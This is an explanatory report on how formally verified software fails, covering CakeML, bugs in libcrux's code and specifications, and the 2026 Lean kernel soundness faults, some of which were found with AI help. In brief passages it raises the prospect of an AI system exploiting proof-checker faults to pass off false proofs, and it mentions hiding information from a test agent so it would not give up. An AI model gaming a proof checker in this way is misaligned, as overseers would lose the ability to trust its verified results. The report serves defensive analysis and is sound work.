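CakeML, a verified compiler for a language based on Standard ML, avoids some of these weaknesses. *The verified CakeML compiler backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) extended the proof to the bytes of the machine code. The proof also covers an assembler and the code that manages memory while the program runs. If a jump is too long to fit in its instruction, the verified assembler stops with an error. CompCert relied on an external assembler to catch such jumps.

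CakeML also removes the need for extraction. Its compiler is a mathematical function defined in the proof assistant HOL4. CakeML explains how the developers turn this function into a program:

1. A tool translates the function into a CakeML program and proves that the program behaves in the same way as the function.
2. HOL4 applies the compiler function to that program, which produces machine code.
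3. The compiler's correctness theorem then shows that this machine code implements the compiler.

Programmers call this *bootstrapping*. It happens entirely inside HOL4, so nobody has to trust an OCaml compiler or any other unproved compiler to preserve the meaning of CakeML.

They still have to trust HOL4. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) explains that bootstrapping cannot remove this need, because a proof assistant with a bug might accept a false proof that it has no bug. It still considers a bootstrapped system much more trustworthy than an ordinary one. *Metamath Zero* (2019) adds that CakeML's bootstrap was incomplete, because CakeML could not compile HOL4. It could compile a simpler proof assistant called Candle, but Candle could not handle much of the reasoning in CakeML's own correctness proof.

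The proof also doesn't cover the processor or the surrounding software. Researchers have used parts of CakeML to build a compiler for device drivers. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) states that users of this compiler must trust both HOL4 and an unverified linker, and must also trust that the processor conforms to Arm's official specification.

Monniaux and Boulmé are not convinced that generating machine code directly from a proof assistant is safer than extraction. Extraction adds the whole OCaml compiler to the trusted computing base, but many people use that compiler and would notice its mistakes. A specialised code generator has fewer users, and its developers have to describe the processor's instructions and the conventions for calling other software correctly. CompCert's history somewhat supports this concern, since errors in such descriptions have been common, while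 extraction has caused no known miscompilation.

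## The libcrux library: bugs on both sides of the verification boundary

CompCert's faults were mostly in code that nobody had proved correct. The cryptographic library libcrux also had many faults in unverified code, but its specifications and proofs contained errors too. Some of these errors survived because the developers' build settings skipped the proofs that would have exposed them.

libcrux comes from Cryspen. According to Cryspen's *About us*, Bhargavan, Franziskus Kiefer and Jonathan Protzenko founded the company in 2021 to apply research tools for verification to commercial software. In June 2026 it moved its cryptographic engineering to a spin-off called CE Labs. The messaging app Signal uses libcrux for the post-quantum encryption standard ML-KEM. bshastry, in *Roughly one in twelve*, puts the number of people who depend on it there at roughly 40 million a day.

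### From Rust to F\*

Part of libcrux comes from HACL\*, the older library that Bhargavan helped to build. Its developers wrote it in F\*, a programming language with a built-in proof assistant, and generated C code from it. A newer tool turns the same code into Rust. For post-quantum algorithms, Cryspen's programmers write Rust directly and verify it as follows:

1. They annotate a Rust function with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result.
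2. A tool called hax translates the function and its annotations into F\*.
3. They write a specification in F\* by hand, following the official standard.
4. F\* asks an automatic solver to prove that the translated function meets its postcondition, which refers to the specification.

The Rust compiler builds the program from the original code, not from the translation. The guarantee therefore depends on hax, F\*, the compiler and the handwritten specification. Programmers can also mark a module as *admitted*, which makes F\* accept its claims without proof. This is convenient while a proof is unfinished or slow to check, but someone has to keep track of which modules are admitted.

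The handwritten specification can be wrong, as happened twice in HACL\*'s nine years of use. Bhargavan reports that both times the developers had to change the code as well as the proofs, which suggests that the code had been proved to meet an incorrect specification. Bugs in HACL\*'s unverified C code were more common, and included byte-order mistakes on platforms that the project's automatic tests did not cover.

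### Faults in the unverified code

In "Verification Theatre", Kobeissi describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages to a public key. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

One of the nine bugs directly affected Signal's users. Signal keeps mixing new secrets into its encryption keys during a conversation, a process called a ratchet, and in 2025 it added a post-quantum version. According to Bhargavan (2025), *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, this version required an unusual interface to ML-KEM, and Cryspen wrote that interface at Signal's request. An ML-KEM ciphertext has two parts, and the sender can compute the first without knowing the recipient's whole public key (Signal, *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol*). In a copy of Signal's code (Signal, *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5*), the first step returns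 960 bytes of ciphertext and 2,080 bytes of saved state. The second step uses the saved state to produce the remaining 128 bytes of ciphertext.

Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, traces the failures to inconsistent byte order in code for different types of processor. The number 2,000, for example, is 7 × 256 + 208, so a program can store it as the bytes 7 and 208 or as 208 and 7. If one piece of code writes 7 and 208 and another reads them in the opposite order, it gets 208 × 256 + 7, or 53,255. Code that uses either order throughout works correctly, so a test can easily miss the mismatch. Signal users on several operating systems could not decrypt some messages until a fix arrived.

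When Signal announced the new ratchet, Bhargavan described libcrux's ML-KEM code as formally verified against crashes, incorrect results and certain leaks of secrets. He did not mention that some of the code behind the new interface had no proof.

Another bug made libcrux generate different keys and signatures from the same seed on an Arm server and an Apple computer. It affected ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard for digital signatures. Filippo Valsorda discovered the bug in November 2025, according to *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, a post by Symbolic Software, the firm where Kobeissi works. Some processors lack an instruction that speeds up the hash function SHA-3, and the code that replaced it passed the wrong arguments. Bhargavan wrote that he had introduced the bug himself, in code that never ran on his test machines.

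The hpke-rs library encrypts each message with a *nonce*, a number that it must never reuse with the same key, and derives the nonce from a 32-bit counter. The counter reaches its limit after about 4.3 billion messages. Rust then stops the program in a test build, but in a release build the counter silently returns to 0 and the nonces repeat, which can let an eavesdropper recover messages. Few applications would send that many messages in one session, but the standard requires a check for this. The check in hpke-rs could never detect the problem because it compared the counter with a value too large for the counter to reach.

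A check in the ML-DSA code also had no effect. A valid signature contains numbers that must be below a bound, 130,994 in the smallest version of ML-DSA. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) explains that a programmer had doubled one constant, so libcrux compared the numbers with 262,066 instead. The signature format cannot represent anything above 131,072, so the check could never fail. A dishonest signer could therefore produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other programs rejected.

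In March 2026, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* reported five more faults in related projects. One program rejected about three quarters of valid signatures of a common type. Each signature contains two 32-byte numbers, and the standard encoding adds a zero byte to any number whose first bit is 1. The program rejected 33-byte numbers, so it accepted a signature only if both first bits were 0, which happens a quarter of the time. Another program, Bertie, did not check whether a website's certificate came from a recognised authority or named the right website, so an impostor could use a certificate it had made itself, even though researchers had verified parts of Bertie's protocol.

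### A wrong constant in the ML-KEM specification

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes three errors in the specification and proofs for ML-KEM. One concerns rounding. To shorten ciphertexts, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 to a few bits, and later expands them again. With d bits, the two operations are:

```
compress(x)   = 2^d × x / 3329, rounded to the nearest whole number
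                (then the remainder after division by 2^d)
decompress(y) = 3329 × y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number
```

A program can round to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor before dividing and then rounding down. For compression, half of 3329 is 1664, ignoring the fraction. For decompression, the program should add half of 2^d. The libcrux specification added 1664 in both cases. With 4 bits, it therefore gave these results:

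| Compressed value | libcrux specification | Official standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 + 1664) / 16 → 104 | (0 + 8) / 16 → 0 |
| 1 | (3329 + 1664) / 16 → 312 | (3329 + 8) / 16 → 208 |

The specification and the standard disagree on every input for all the sizes that ML-KEM uses except 11 bits, where they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs. Symbolic Software therefore exaggerates when it writes that they disagree on every input.

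The Rust code rounded correctly, so an attempt to prove in F\* that it met this specification would have failed and exposed the error. But the developers had admitted the module that connected the code to the specification, so F\* never checked it. The error had been in the specification since Bhargavan wrote its first version in August 2024.

The specification also left out a step of encryption. To multiply polynomials quickly, ML-KEM converts them into another form, called NTT form, and then converts the result back. The specification skipped the second conversion for one part of the ciphertext, so it added a result in NTT form to polynomials in ordinary form, which gives the wrong answer. Again, the Rust code and the English comment above it were correct, but the code's formal postcondition repeated the mistake.

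The last of the three errors was a false lemma. It stated that a function for reading 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, returns only 0 or 1. A programmer had apparently copied the lemma from the function for 1-bit numbers without changing the limit. F\* did not catch the error because the default build settings told it to accept a list of slow modules without fully checking them. Cryspen nevertheless listed "yes" for this module's correctness in its status document, while a comment in the module's file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F\* had not fully checked it.

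### The false multiplication axiom

Modern Intel and AMD processors have instructions, called AVX2, that perform many calculations at once. F\* cannot see inside a processor, so Cryspen had to describe these instructions in F\* before verifying ML-DSA code that uses them. One definition was supposed to multiply two numbers:

```
multiply(x, y) = x × x
```

One of the AVX2 instructions multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products. Its faulty definition multiplies x by x instead of x by y. For the pairs (2, 5) and (3, 7), it therefore returns 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13 instead of 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31.

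The developers had hidden this definition from the solver and instead supplied facts about multiplication as axioms, for example that anything times 0 is 0. These facts are true of ordinary multiplication but false of the definition, by which 3 times 0 is 9. The axioms and the definition together imply that 9 equals 0, and one can prove anything from a contradiction.

Symbolic Software concludes that F\* would accept incorrect code, and calls the proofs that depend on these axioms unsound. Its own explanation suggests a narrower danger. While the definition stays hidden, the solver uses only the axioms, which describe multiplication correctly. Proving something false would require a step that exposes the definition, and Symbolic Software did not present one. The running program was also unaffected, because the processor multiplies correctly whatever the F\* file contains. But an inconsistent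 foundation is a poor basis for a guarantee, and F\* could not report the inconsistency because it accepts axioms without proof.

### Five types of failure, and Amazon's library

Kobeissi sorts such failures into five types. The table follows Red Sky Alliance's description and pairs each with a fault that fits it.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| A processor-specific operation differs from its model | The replacement for the SHA-3 instruction uses the wrong arguments |
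| Code that calls a verified routine omits a check or mishandles an error | The routine correctly reports a malformed message, but its caller crashes |
| The specification omits something that users need | libcrux accepts two different signatures where some cryptocurrencies allow only one |
| Connecting code combines verified parts incorrectly | An ML-DSA check looks at the previous row's count instead of the current one |
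| The specification or proof is wrong | The ML-KEM specification rounds with the wrong constant |

Kobeissi found the same types of problem in the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, but judged that Amazon managed them differently. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon says that its proofs cover only parts of the library, checks the proofs automatically whenever the code changes, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified for which processors. Galois, which did some of the verification, was similarly careful in describing it. Dodds (2022), in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*, wrote that Galois had verified "key properties" of the library.

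Bhargavan writes that Cryspen's projects rerun their proofs with every change. However, Symbolic Software found no setting in libcrux's public files that turned on the proofs for modules that are slow to verify. An automatic check could therefore pass without verifying those modules.

### The developers' answer and the dispute

Bhargavan published his account on 12 February 2026, a week after Symbolic Software's first post. He wrote that not all of libcrux was verified, that its documentation listed the proved modules and properties, and that the library was still a pre-release version. He advised anyone planning to use it to ask the developers first whether it was mature enough. He also noted that Cryspen does not prove that the compiled program is free of side channels.

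He acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and added, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". He said Cryspen would be very interested to hear of a bug that verification should have caught. Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM errors the same day and the multiplication error a week later.

Whether these findings refute Bhargavan depends on what "verified code" includes. In all four cases the Rust code was right and the specification or proof was wrong, so Symbolic Software did not show that libcrux code with a completed proof gives a wrong answer. Testing also supports the ML-KEM code. bshastry made 77.7 million automated comparisons of libcrux with two other implementations and found no difference in their main results, although the tests reached only about 60% of the relevant libcrux code. But Cryspen's documentation had listed modules as proved correct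 when its tools had skipped their proofs.

Cryspen fixed the two faults in the ML-DSA signature check on 4 March and credited the person who found them. Judging by their titles, none of its later blog posts replies to Kobeissi's papers, but Cryspen did change its advertising. On an older product page, *The Formally Verified Crypto Library*, it promised "the highest level of assurance" that the library was safe and had no bugs. The newer page, *libcrux*, is much closer to what the proofs support. There Cryspen claims only to eliminate certain kinds of bug from "large sections of its codebase" and warns that the library is a pre-release.

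The two companies disagree more sharply about how Symbolic Software reported the bugs. Symbolic Software says that it publicly submitted four fixes, and that Cryspen closed them, blocked its account, called the disclosures "irresponsible", and later used the fixes without giving credit. It also accuses Cryspen of understating the nonce bug by rating it "medium", and of never announcing the SHA-3 bug, for which an outside developer filed the only advisory. In its *Security Policy*, Cryspen asks people to report vulnerabilities privately, says that it will close reports that do not follow the policy, and promises advisories for every release with bug fixes from February 2026 onwards.

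Both sides have commercial interests. Symbolic Software sells audits of cryptographic software, and in May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs. Cryspen sells verification and support. The code is public, so anyone can check the technical findings independently, but much of the account of closed reports and missing credit comes from Symbolic Software alone.

### Gaps in the translation

A proof in F\* is useful only if hax translates the Rust code faithfully. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines this step with five small programs. Each compiles, passes ordinary tests and goes through hax without a warning, but its F\* version fails to capture something important for security. The programs are demonstrations and do not show bugs in libcrux.

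One of them exploits a command that tells F\* to assume a fact. The program should set a certain bit of a secret key to 0, but sets it to 1 by mistake. The next line tells F\* to assume that the bit is 0. This assumption contradicts the code, so F\* can prove any claim about the rest of the function. This only happens if a programmer writes a false assumption, and reviewers can search for such commands. They do appear in real software, including Signal's ratchet code, which tells F\* to assume that the first step of ML-KEM encryption succeeds and that its saved state has the expected length. These assumptions may well be true, but the proof does not establish them.

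Another demonstration involves integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its type. F\* treats overflow as an error that stops the program, as a Rust test build does, but a release build continues with a wrong number. The same difference made the hpke-rs counter dangerous. It causes trouble only if code calls a verified function with inputs that violate its precondition. If the calling code is also verified, F\* requires it to meet the precondition.

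Two of the programs contain loops that repeat until some condition holds. To prove that such a loop ends, F\* needs a number that gets smaller with every repetition. If the programmer does not provide one, hax uses 0 every time, so F\* would have to prove that 0 is less than 0 and cannot prove anything useful about the loop. ML-DSA uses such a loop to discard signatures that would reveal information about the secret key.

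A full check should fail on an impossible goal, so this gap is dangerous mainly when developers admit the module. A tutorial for hax's Lean version describes the same default and tells programmers to supply their own number. Both loop programs failed F\*'s full check and the other three programs passed, although Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* attributes the failures to an unrelated limitation of the solver.

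The last program uses the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates the bits of 32-bit numbers by fixed distances. The hax library for F\* specifies only that a rotation returns a 32-bit number, not which one. F\* can still prove that the program does not crash, but not what the cipher computes.

Symbolic Software also confirmed that hax gives real guarantees for simpler code. For ordinary arithmetic and loops with a fixed number of repetitions, F\* checks every possible overflow and rejects functions that violate their postconditions. The firm told hax's developers about the loop problem before publishing and said correcting the default would take one line.

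Cryspen has not answered the paper directly, but it has since changed part of the tool. Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) adds a new way to translate Rust into Lean with Aeneas, the translator that Ho and colleagues used for SymCrypt. Kobeissi had named Aeneas as an example of the approach needed to close two of the gaps he found, though Cryspen does not present the change as a response to him. Proofs in F\* still depend on the older translator.

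## Lean: faults in the runtime and in the proof checker

Lean checks the proofs about SymCrypt and those from Cryspen's new method for verifying Rust. In the summer of 2026, AI models helped people find several ways to make Lean's proof kernel accept false statements.

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. According to Broekhoff (2025), Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013. The current version, Lean 4, officially came out in 2023.

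### What the kernel checks

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B, and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel works out the function's type and compares it with the theorem. A compiler does the same kind of check when it rejects a function that is meant to return a number but returns text.

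People seldom write such expressions by hand. They use *tactics*, programs that search for a proof, and can write new tactics themselves. If a tactic makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the expression it produces. Only a fault in the small kernel should therefore let a wrong proof through, though faults elsewhere can stop Lean from finding a proof.

To run a Lean program, a compiler translates it into machine code, which relies on the *runtime*, a library that reserves memory, reads files and does other basic jobs. A theorem about a Lean function concerns the function's definition in Lean's logic, so it holds for the running program only if the compiler and the runtime implement that definition correctly.

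### lean-zip

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved theorems about it, without human help. One of the main theorems about this program, lean-zip, is as follows:

> For any data smaller than one gigabyte, compressing it at any compression level and then decompressing it gives back the original data.

Slides from Lean (2026) show a later version of the theorem, which replaces the one-gigabyte limit with a maximum size that the caller chooses. Both versions apply only to compressed data that lean-zip produced, so neither covers what happens when an attacker sends a file that no normal compressor would create.

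Kiran Gopinathan describes testing the program with a Claude agent in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. He also removed an optional link to the original zlib, which is written in C. The agent then set up 16 *fuzzers*, programs that run software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed. They ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib.

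It found no memory errors in the Lean application code but found two faults elsewhere, one of them in Lean's runtime. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, using 64-bit arithmetic. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits, the sum is 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the program reads up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

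The second fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. This code read the size stated in the file and tried to allocate that much memory, without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes crashed the program. The standard unzip program handles such files properly. No theorems had been proved about the archive code. The faults that Csmith found in CompCert were likewise in unproved code, in the compiler's front end.

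Gopinathan considers the application code's clean record the more remarkable result. That record is good evidence of memory safety but weaker evidence for the round-trip theorem, because the tools looked mainly for crashes and memory errors. The agent itself credited Lean's type system, which gives programmers much of the same protection even if they prove nothing about compression.

### Levels of checking

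A fault in the runtime can harm a verified program while leaving its theorem true. A fault in the kernel is worse, since the theorem itself may be false. Lean's developers distinguish two situations in *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference. An honest author may make mistakes but is trying to produce a valid proof. A malicious one tries to exploit Lean's faults. The chapter counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed among the malicious ones, and describes four levels of checking:

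| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem | The proof may use another theorem whose own proof is unfinished |
| A list of the axioms used | It exposes unfinished proofs and added axioms | A program may have bypassed the kernel |
| lean4checker | It runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | An attacker may have tampered with the stored files |
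| comparator | It builds the proof in isolation, compares the theorem with a trusted copy, and can run a second checker | The trusted copy may state the wrong theorem, or all the checkers may have faults |

An attacker can bypass the kernel because Lean runs *metaprograms*, programs such as tactics that construct definitions and proofs while Lean processes a file. In January 2026, Hanson's *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* used a metaprogram to pass off −4,294,967,296 as a natural number, although natural numbers cannot be negative. Lean then accepted both that the fake number was not at most 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 and that it was not greater than that. Hanson used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

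Exploiting the first kernel fault of the summer also required a metaprogram running alongside the kernel. Patrick Hulin found the fault with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on 22 July. The developers pointed out that such a metaprogram already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and that the fault did not affect comparator.

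### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Comparator was vulnerable to the next fault. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains that the proof is wrong and exploits a fault in the kernel.

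The fault involved definitions of new types. Suppose that `Labelled X n` is a type of box that holds one item of type X, where n is a label that appears in the name of the type but is not stored in the box. A programmer then defines a new type, Tree, as follows:

```
a Tree contains a box of type  Labelled Tree e
```

Here e can be any expression of the right type. Because Tree appears inside another type, the kernel creates an auxiliary type from the contents of the box and checks that instead. The box contains only a Tree, so the label e disappears, and the kernel never checks whether e makes sense. Kumar's proof put a nonsensical expression in such a position and used it to derive a contradiction.

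Lean normally checks e before passing the definition to the kernel, so an ordinary source file could not trigger the fault. A metaprogram could trigger it by sending the definition directly to the kernel, which is designed so that users don't have to trust the earlier check.

Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a small example and reported the fault on 28 July. De Moura's postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, states that the developers had a fix an hour later. It describes the fault as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic. According to Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), all versions before 4.32.2 were affected.

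In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the same fault to prove that 0 = 1 without any axioms, and Lean accepted the proof at its strictest setting. An attacker would still have to persuade the victim to build a project or import a library that contained the malicious metaprogram. But programmers routinely use libraries by strangers, and Brossard compares the danger to other software supply-chain attacks.

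### Why the second checker failed too

Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda checked the hidden expression e, so it did not have the official kernel's fault, but it had a different one. In Lean, a *projection* extracts one field from a structured value, such as the date from a calendar entry, and names the type of structure it expects. nanoda did not verify this name, so it could accept a projection meant for one type of structure when the value belonged to another. Kumar's proof hid such a projection in the place that the official kernel did not check.

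Jeremy Chen had independently reported the fault in nanoda, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the fault in Lean, so the proof passed only an outdated copy of nanoda. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair to Lean, suggested that both faults were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

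A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's fault. It is a separate program written in Lean, but its code for defining types is a translation of the official kernel's code.

### More faults in August

Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the Collatz affair, "This is going to keep happening." The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists twelve kernel changes. Five of them, including the two July repairs, fixed definite soundness bugs. Two of those bugs could let an invalid proof pass comparator if the user had not switched on a second checker.

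Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more, which he had found with the company's internal models. The developers fixed them on 21 August in *Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026).

One fault was in how the kernel stores which expressions are equal. Its equality test is incomplete, so it can find that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to find that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal and treated all members of a group as equal. Whether it accepted A and C as equal therefore depended on whether it had already compared A with B and B with C. An exploit used these changing answers to get an inconsistent definition past the kernel.

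Another fault was in how the kernel recognises statements. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, because only the existence of a proof matters. The kernel must therefore prevent anyone from reading data stored in a proof. Otherwise one proof could contain "true" and another "false", and since the two proofs are equal, true would equal false. But when the kernel could not determine whether a type was a statement, it treated the type as if it were not one, which allowed an exploit to read data stored in a proof.

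The last of the three began in the runtime, which the official kernel also uses. To determine when it can reuse memory, the runtime counts the references to each object with a 32-bit counter. An exploit could create enough references to overflow the counter, which made the runtime treat memory that was still in use as free. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this could lead to a proof of a false statement. The same release required a newer version of GMP, an arithmetic library that Lean uses, because errors in older versions could also cause wrong results. Even if a proof assistant's logical core is small, its trusted computing base also includes the runtime and libraries that the core uses.

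The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) stresses that all three of Selsam's exploits need deliberately constructed input. They matter much more to someone checking proofs from an untrusted source than to a team checking its own. The Collatz fault had been in every earlier version of Lean 4, so the sudden run of discoveries reflects a more determined search and doesn't necessarily mean the kernel had got worse.

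Other proof assistants have had such faults too, including Coq and, as Machine Logic notes, Isabelle. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the developers of the proof assistant Agda had 9 open and 74 closed reports labelled "false". The essay warns that an AI system with an incentive to produce proofs may learn to exploit such faults, though its authors knew of no case in which one had. A commenter replied that Lean's weakness against attackers came from a lack of effort, not any fundamental difficulty. The commenter also believed that the kernel had no known holes, which soon ceased to be true. The speed of the repairs supports the commenter's first claim, since each fault had a definite cause that the developers could remove.

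### When the compiler acts as a witness

The security company Trail of Bits produced a different false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and described it in *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. By comparison, Anthropic's genuine proof of the theorem in Lean takes 13 million lines.

Some proofs depend on long calculations, which the kernel can do itself, but slowly. Lean therefore offers *native evaluation*, which compiles the calculation, runs it as an ordinary program, and adds the answer as an axiom. This is much faster, but the theorem then depends on the compiler and the runtime being correct.

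Trail of Bits found a function for which the two methods disagree, while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with a way of reviewing code. The function extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, it should return the empty text, and by its definition in Lean's logic it does. The compiled version returned the entire text. Combining the two results gives:

```
by the logical definition:   extract("a truly marvelous proof", huge position) = ""
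by native evaluation:        extract("a truly marvelous proof", huge position) = "a truly marvelous proof"
therefore:                   "" = "a truly marvelous proof"
```

Any statement can be proved from this contradiction. The kernel still worked correctly. It checks whether a theorem follows from the axioms, and this one did, because one of the axioms was false. Lean's list of the axioms used would have shown an extra one, created by native evaluation, besides the three standard ones. The tick marks in the editor did not show this. External checkers cannot verify the calculation behind that axiom, because they have no access to Lean's compiler and so cannot repeat it.

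The fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for a related memory error about three hours after the report. They removed the disagreement itself five days after the report.

### What a second checker adds

Running a second checker is the developers' main defence against faults that remain in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference recommends it for high-risk uses and gives "unaligned AI" as an example. It is still optional, and nanoda, one such checker, is switched off in Lean's sample configuration for comparator.

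If A and B are two checkers and somebody submits a wrong proof, then:

Pr[both accept it] = Pr[A accepts it] × Pr[B accepts it, given that A did]

Suppose that each checker accepts one in a thousand of the wrong proofs that faulty tactics produce by accident. If their faults are independent, both accept only one in a million. But if B is a copy of A, the second factor is 1 and B adds nothing. The 2026 faults lie at various points between these extremes:

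| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked label in a definition | Did not share it, but had a different fault that the same proof could exploit | Shared it, through translated code |
| Remembered equalities | Rejected both exploits | Rejected a related exploit |
| Failure to recognise a statement | Accepted the false proof | Believed to be unaffected |
| Overflow of the reference counter | Unaffected, because it does not use Lean's runtime | Uses Lean's runtime |

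An adversary changes the calculation because it searches for a wrong proof that both checkers accept, rather than submitting wrong proofs at random. Suppose that, with the time and money available, it has a 90% chance of finding a usable fault in each checker. If the two searches succeed independently and the adversary can combine the faults, it gets a wrong proof past both checkers with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the second checker hardly helps. If each search has only a 10% chance, the probability falls to 1%. The second checker also adds to the adversary's work rather than multiplying it, so if each search takes a week, the two together take two weeks.

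Combining two faults can be difficult, however. Suppose that checker A wrongly accepts one kind of bad expression and checker B another. A proof that contains both kinds fails, because each checker rejects the expression that the other accepts. The Collatz fault was unusually convenient for an attacker because the official kernel ignored part of the definition. Kumar's proof could put anything there, including the one kind of error that nanoda would miss. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that this makes it possible to exploit the fault together with unrelated faults in other checkers. The attacker also needs both faults to be unfixed at the same time, so users gain more from a second checker if they keep it up to date.

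Adding more checkers makes the attacker's task harder still and helps developers find faults, since any disagreement between two checkers shows that one of them is wrong. Lean's developers run a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, where anyone can submit a checker. Lean's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* gives the results for one of Selsam's exploits. Of 18 programs, 15 rejected it, including the repaired official kernel and nanoda. An old version of the official kernel and "parse-only" accepted it, and one program gave no verdict. At least two of the programs have names that suggest they derive from nanoda, so the 15 rejections are not all independent.

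The developers have also made the official kernel check the rules it generates for reasoning about each new type it defines. Until August, it accepted these rules without checking them. Now a mistake in generating them does not necessarily lead to a false theorem.

A more ambitious defence is to prove a checker correct. Mario Carneiro wrote the checker lean4lean as a step towards this. A completed proof would show that the checker accepts only what the rules of Lean's logic allow, which would exclude faults like the one behind the Collatz disproof, but it would leave open whether the rules themselves are consistent. Because lean4lean is written in Lean, even a verified version would depend on Lean's compiler and runtime, including the reference counter that Selsam's exploit overflowed.

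## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A system with a proof can fail because an attacker has powers that the model omits, an assumption is false, a component outside the proof is faulty, the specification is wrong, or the proof or its checker is wrong. Most of the eight cases involve more than one of these.

| Case | What researchers proved | What failed | Kind of failure | Had anyone written down the failed assumption? | Was a proved statement false? | Repair |
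|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-OAEP and SSH | Messages stay secret under chosen-ciphertext attack | Receivers revealed why decryption failed; SSH's counters did not start at zero | Omitted power; false assumption | Partly for RSA-OAEP; not visibly for SSH | No, but a widely credited proof of OAEP did not exist | Uniform errors, finer models, software fixes |
| Constant-time code | Secrets do not affect branches or addresses | Compilers added branches; processors leaked through prefetching and clock speed | Outside component; omitted power | Partly | No | Checks on machine code, hardware contracts |
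| Quantum key distribution | Eve cannot learn the key unnoticed | Bright light gave Eve control of the detectors | False assumption | Yes | No | Protocols that need not trust the detectors |
| Trusted hardware (VRASED, Sancus) | Attestation is genuine; interrupts leak nothing new | Hardware and attackers did things that the models excluded | Omitted power; false assumption; wrong proof | Partly | Yes | Patches, which left further leaks |
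| seL4 | The C code meets its specification | Cache operations crashed verified kernels | False assumption | Yes | No | A missing check |
| CompCert | Compilation preserves a program's behaviour | Unproved stages miscompiled programs; processor models had errors | Outside component; wrong specification | Partly | No | A longer proof, corrected models |
| libcrux | Parts of the code meet official standards | Unproved code had bugs; specifications and lemmas had errors | Outside component; wrong specification; wrong proof | Partly | Yes, a lemma that the tool had not fully checked | Code fixes, narrower advertising |
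| Lean | The program lean-zip restores whatever it compresses | The runtime overflowed; the proof kernel accepted contradictions | Outside component; wrong checker | Yes | Not for lean-zip, but the kernel accepted 0 = 1 | Kernel fixes, second checkers |

In five of the eight cases, nobody has found a false theorem. These systems failed where the real hardware, software or attacker differed from the model. The clearest exception is Sancus, whose pen-and-paper theorem did not hold even for its own model. Computer checking makes such errors much less likely, but only if the checker is sound and the developers run it. Lean's kernel was unsound, and libcrux's build settings skipped proof checks.

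Writing an assumption down did not ensure that anyone checked it. seL4's developers stated their assumption about cache operations in 2009, but a crash that violated it remained possible until 2026. Because the assumption was published, people could see at once which guarantees the failure affected. In SSH, the assumption about counters appeared only in a separate document, and seven years passed before researchers exploited it.

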